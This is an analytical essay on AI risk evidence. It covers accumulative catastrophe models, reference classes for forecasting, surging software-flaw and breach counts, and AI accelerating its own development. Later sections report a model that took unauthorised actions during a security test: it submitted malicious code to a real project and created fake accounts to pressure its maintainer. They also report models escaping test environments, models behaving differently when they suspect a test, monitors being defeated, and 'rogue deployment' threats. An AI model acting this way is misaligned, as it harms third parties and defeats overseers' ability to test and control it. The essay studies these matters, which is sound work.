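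In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could be gravely dangerous even if its capabilities never jump suddenly. In a decisive catastrophe, an extremely capable system abruptly causes human extinction or permanent collapse, as when an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

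Kasirzadeh gives an example, set in 2040, of a catastrophe that no single AI system was powerful enough to cause. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, governments watch everybody, and criminals break into household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe their governments, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

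Suppose society has 100 points of resilience, loses 5 with each disruption, and regains 10 a year, up to the maximum. With two disruptions a year, it stays near 100 indefinitely. With three, it loses a net 5 points a year and is down to 40 after 12 years. A shock that takes away 50 points would then destroy society, though it could have survived the same shock at the start.

So even this slow route to disaster has two thresholds, both in society rather than in AI: the point at which disruptions arrive faster than people can repair the damage, and the final collapse. Someone watching only AI capability would see nothing unusual at either, but tracking how long hospitals, banks and courts take to recover might give years of warning. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. Decisive risks, by contrast, call for central control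 of advanced AI.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is an awkward example, because economies also recovered. People respond to repeated damage by strengthening their defences, so the recovery rate may rise with the number of disruptions. The 2040 story doesn't show which would rise faster, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the theory needs simulations and data.

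Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's concern about inequality, surveillance and lost trust, and think such harms matter more than an AI takeover, but they doubt that the harms would be existential. They also object that Kasirzadeh still relies on malicious actors such as cyberattackers, while they expect most of the damage to come from businesses pursuing profit as usual.

### Which past cases to compare

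Electricity, pathogens, software and chess each support a different forecast, so the choice of reference class largely decides the answer. A standard formula for estimating the chance of something from few cases, Laplace's rule of succession, shows by how much:

(times it happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2).

Suppose someone compares AI with 20 general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, none of which ended humanity. The formula gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next one will, or about 4.5 percent. If the reference class is 1,000 important inventions, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. If AI belongs in a class of its own, there are no past cases and the formula gives 50 percent. That last figure isn't credible, because it reflects only the formula's starting assumption that every rate is equally likely. The other two estimates draw on the same historical record but differ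 by a factor of 45 because they use different reference classes.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no useful reference class for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. They also assume that AI will spread as earlier technologies did unless there is specific evidence that it won't. These positions are compatible, because past technologies can help predict how quickly organisations change even if they are a poor guide to whether AI could escape control. But they can't use the history of electricity to show that the chance of catastrophe is low.

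The May 2026 essay disputes the comparison even for adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compared generative AI with the personal computer, which 20 percent of American adults had adopted within three years. The essay's comparison is with smartphones, search engines and social media, which caught on in years rather than decades. These are the better guide to how many people will try AI, since most people already own the device they need. But personal computers are the better guide to when AI will change the economy, because employers had to reorganise work before they benefited from the machines.

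The essay uses chess as another kind of precedent, a warning to anyone who says that AI will never outdo people at something. In 1996 the chess master David Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat Deep Blue in all six games. Kasparov lost one of them, and then lost the rematch in 1997. But the author chose this example knowing how it ended, just as people who list foolish fears of new technology choose theirs. A fair count would also include machines that disappointed, such as Watson.

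A choice of reference class needs a reason that doesn't depend on how the cases turned out. The best reason is that the old cases and the new one share the mechanism that would produce the result. Medical devices are a good guide to how fast hospitals will adopt AI, because the same regulators and doctors will decide. Computer worms are a good guide to how copies of a harmful program spread, but not to how an agent responds when a defender blocks it. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is relevant if intelligence by itself confers power, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

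No past technology, including iron and railways, came close to planning and building its own successor. Estimates of the risk from one that does have to come from measuring the feedback in AI research itself. Naam and Cunningham and colleagues have both tried to do this, but their answers still differ by a factor of three to six.

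## What field data show about AI's scale and autonomy

The feedback in AI research happens inside a few companies, where outsiders rarely see it, but software security has a better public record. People who find a flaw in a program can report it to an international catalogue, which gives it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Several organisations also list the flaws that attackers have used. Counts from these sources go back years, so they should show any sudden change.

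### Software flaws

The CVE catalogue gained 48,244 flaws in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024 (Help Net Security, *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*, 2026). By 18 November 2026, that year's count had reached 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). At 20 percent growth a year, the annual count would have taken almost four years to double, but it doubled in ten and a half months. That is a clear break from the trend, though AI Impacts wouldn't have counted it, because it ignored jumps worth less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

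Most of the jump came in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 new flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month, up from 4,000 a month in 2025. If both counts cover the same records, the next eleven weeks brought at least 42,000 more, or over 16,000 a month. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026), more than in any earlier full year.

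More known flaws needn't mean more harm, because the flaws were already in the software and finding one gives its maker a chance to fix it. The number that attackers exploit matters more. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the exploited share of known flaws has stayed near 1.4 percent, according to the security firm VulnCheck. If so, exploited flaws roughly doubled along with known ones, with no separate jump in exploitation.

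VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year, quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), show even slower growth in exploitation. Known flaws rose by 45 percent from the previous six months and exploited flaws by 10 percent, so the ratio of exploited to known flaws fell by about a quarter. The ratio also depends on which flaws are counted. Attackers used 422 of the flaws published in 2025, about 1 percent, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck first saw 884 flaws of any age exploited that year, a number equal to 1.8 percent of the flaws published in 2025. Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate a ratio between the two series. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers,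 which raises the count of known flaws without increasing the danger.

Attackers have so far exploited security flaws found with AI about as often as flaws overall. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent. Because there were so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Patrick Garrity, the researcher behind these figures, concludes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that frontier AI is for now more likely to help defenders than attackers.

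It is too early to be sure, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Among flaws that VulnCheck listed as exploited, the median delay was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Most of the autumn's flaws are newer than that. VulnCheck partly avoids this problem by separately counting flaws that attackers used within 31 days. It found roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, about as many as before, even though there were many more new flaws.

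It is harder to establish how much of the surge is due to AI than to show that the surge happened. METR checked who received credit for each flaw. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the number of new flaws rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and 18 of the 39 were confirmed AI discoveries. AI received credit for only 11 percent of Firefox's flaws and 1.3 percent of Microsoft's. But Microsoft attributes its volume to language models, so the credits probably miss many AI discoveries. METR also considers another explanation, that people are spending far more money looking for flaws, some of it on traditional methods and out of fear of AI.

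Not all of the extra flaws are trivial. In cURL, a program that transfers data for many other programs, the number rated above "low" severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 by late June. Counts of published attack code are less reliable. VulnCheck's reviewers had looked at more than 17,800 examples and write-ups by mid-August, but Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the most common reason they rejected a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no attack code.

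The backlog of unfixed flaws is worrying. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in other people's software, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had used one. A later count in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) listed 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Anyone with a similar model could also find the unfixed flaws, so a low exploitation rate so far doesn't make them safe.

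### Attacks and breaches

A list of exploited flaws counts a flaw once whether attackers use it once or against thousands of victims, so attacks can multiply while the list barely grows. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, which came from 12 internet addresses and used eight flaws. These attacks added eight entries to VulnCheck's list and none to the US government's.

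Breach reports are closer to actual harm than counts of new flaws. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or under 7 a day. The daily rate rose about eightfold, while the monthly number of new flaws a little more than doubled between the first eight months of the year and the autumn. If the reports are a fair measure of break-ins, harm rose much faster than the discovery of new flaws.

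The eightfold rise in reported breaches may not reflect an equal rise in break-ins. When attackers break into a service that 300 companies use, and each company reports it, one break-in produces 300 reports. News about AI hacking may also have led companies to check their systems and find older intrusions. The figure covers only sixteen days, and unusual figures are more likely to make the news. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but that is only an impression. Counting separate break-ins by the date they happened, over several months, would show how much of the rise is real.

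On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

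This is reassuring about what AI can do, but less so about how much harm it can cause, because a fall in the cost of an attack can produce a threshold effect without any new technique. If breaking into a small company brings in $500 on average and takes $600 of a skilled person's time, a criminal has no reason to try. If the cost falls to $400, every such company is worth attacking. Companies differ in what they are worth to a thief, which makes the change more gradual. But criminals don't adopt AI slowly, as hospitals do, and they can all cut their costs in the same month.

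Defenders have also sped up. The security-testing company Synack found that its customers took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's coverage of its report. Synack also says attackers now need only hours to exploit a new flaw, which is true of OpenEMR but not of the typical exploited flaw in VulnCheck's data. Synack and VulnCheck both sell security services, so alarming figures may help their sales.

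Even perfect counts of ordinary attacks could be the same whether or not AI had also created a small yearly chance of a disaster a thousand times worse than any so far. A run of small harms therefore neither proves nor rules out a threshold beyond which harm becomes much larger. Small harms are evidence about such a disaster only if it would require some of the same steps, in which case it is useful to know which steps attackers can now complete.

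### An AI agent that acted against a real project

Nearly all these attacks had a person behind them. The clearest recent case of an AI system choosing a harmful course by itself came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

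The testers had given the model internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking, so the test doesn't show what an ordinary customer's copy would do. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI has only the autonomy people grant it fits what the testers did, but the project's maintainer had granted the model no autonomy.

The model may have attacked because it thought the exercise was a simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario many times to test this. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, though the model may not have believed it. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its actions, which is a problem for any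 safety test that consists of asking questions.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. For example, a model might never attack when it suspects a test and attack half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 10 percent of runs, it attacks in 45 percent of them. If it suspects one in 60 percent, it attacks in 20 percent, though its behaviour in situations it believes are real hasn't changed. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November that makes this a practical concern. Across 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

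A single incident proves that something can happen, but it is almost useless for estimating how often. If one incident occurs in a set of tests, the average over many repeats of that set could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. The replays are better evidence, but only about this scenario. There have also been other incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had reached the internet from other companies' test environments on three occasions and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The normal safeguards were off in those cases too, and the environments were misconfigured.

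Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Misconfiguration explains how a model could reach outside systems, but not why it then broke into them. None of these cases shows whether autonomy arrived suddenly. Finding out would require running the same scenario on a series of older and newer models that couldn't recognise it as a test.

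### AI's part in its own development

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Between August and October 2026, its staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

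If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI added 80 percent of the old pace, and progress without it would have been 1.2 times the old pace. Applying the same share to METR's range puts AI's contribution between 24 and 160 percent of the old pace, so the finding is compatible with either a modest or a very large effect.

The choice of comparison period may also exaggerate the speed-up. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, where improvement may be fastest. Other changes in the field could account for part of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, apparently because developers began to train models to reason at length. People could have invented this better training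 method without help from AI.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, with good reason. In a trial reported by METR (2025), experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed that it made them faster. The slowdown doesn't carry over to today's tools, since the trial used those of early 2025, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to doubt self-reported gains.

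A large gain for each person could still be consistent with only a doubling for the company. If a ten-week project consists of five weeks of staff work and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run, staff who work 12 times as fast finish it in 5.4 weeks, so the project goes less than twice as fast. Kwa (2026) uses the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024, and he calculates that AI coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

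METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but outsiders can't check most of its reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR (2026) had already objected that the February edition missed the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research.

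In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration at its own laboratory, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) later reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

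These statements are hard but not impossible to reconcile. AI might have replaced other sources of progress without raising the total, or its effect might be too recent to appear in the October index. The two companies also use different indexes, and DeepMind assessed itself, whereas Anthropic allowed outside scrutiny. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than either assessment. The evidence doesn't settle whether AI has sped up the whole industry or mainly one company, which matters a great deal for judging whether the chain reaction in AI research is close to sustaining itself.

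Until recently, public records of progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. METR examined seven of them in August and found none. One tracked Stockfish, a free chess engine, which was still gaining about 50 Elo points a year. Another tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two very large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by just 0.0024, to 2.3713.

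In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes a proof OpenAI released the following month that no method can do better. The fall was about fifty times as large as the previous six improvements combined. It would have taken roughly 700 years at the pace since 2010, and about 15 years at the average pace since 1969, which includes much faster early progress. METR's August finding was correct but out of date within about two months. The exponent measures a mathematical result, not harm, but its fall shows that a large change can follow a flat trend.

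### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed that estimate in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

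After seeing evidence the company withheld from the public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. METR's *Updates* record that a staff member spent three weeks in March trying to defeat parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both attempts uncovered new weaknesses.

If the risk is low because models have limited ability, the absence of a catastrophe reveals very little about what they would do with more. The British test is one of the few pieces of evidence about what a model would do if it could, and its result is worrying. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that by the spring of 2026, agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. A minimal rogue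 deployment is far from a catastrophe, but the difference is largely one of capability, which companies are working to increase.

METR's judgement therefore holds only for a limited time, and faster progress shortens that time whether risk grows smoothly or jumps. If the models of July 2026 were two years short of being dangerous at the old pace, that margin would last about 18 months at 1.3 times the old pace, one year at twice the pace, and 8 months at three times. Even people who agreed on the size of the margin could disagree by about 10 months on when it runs out.
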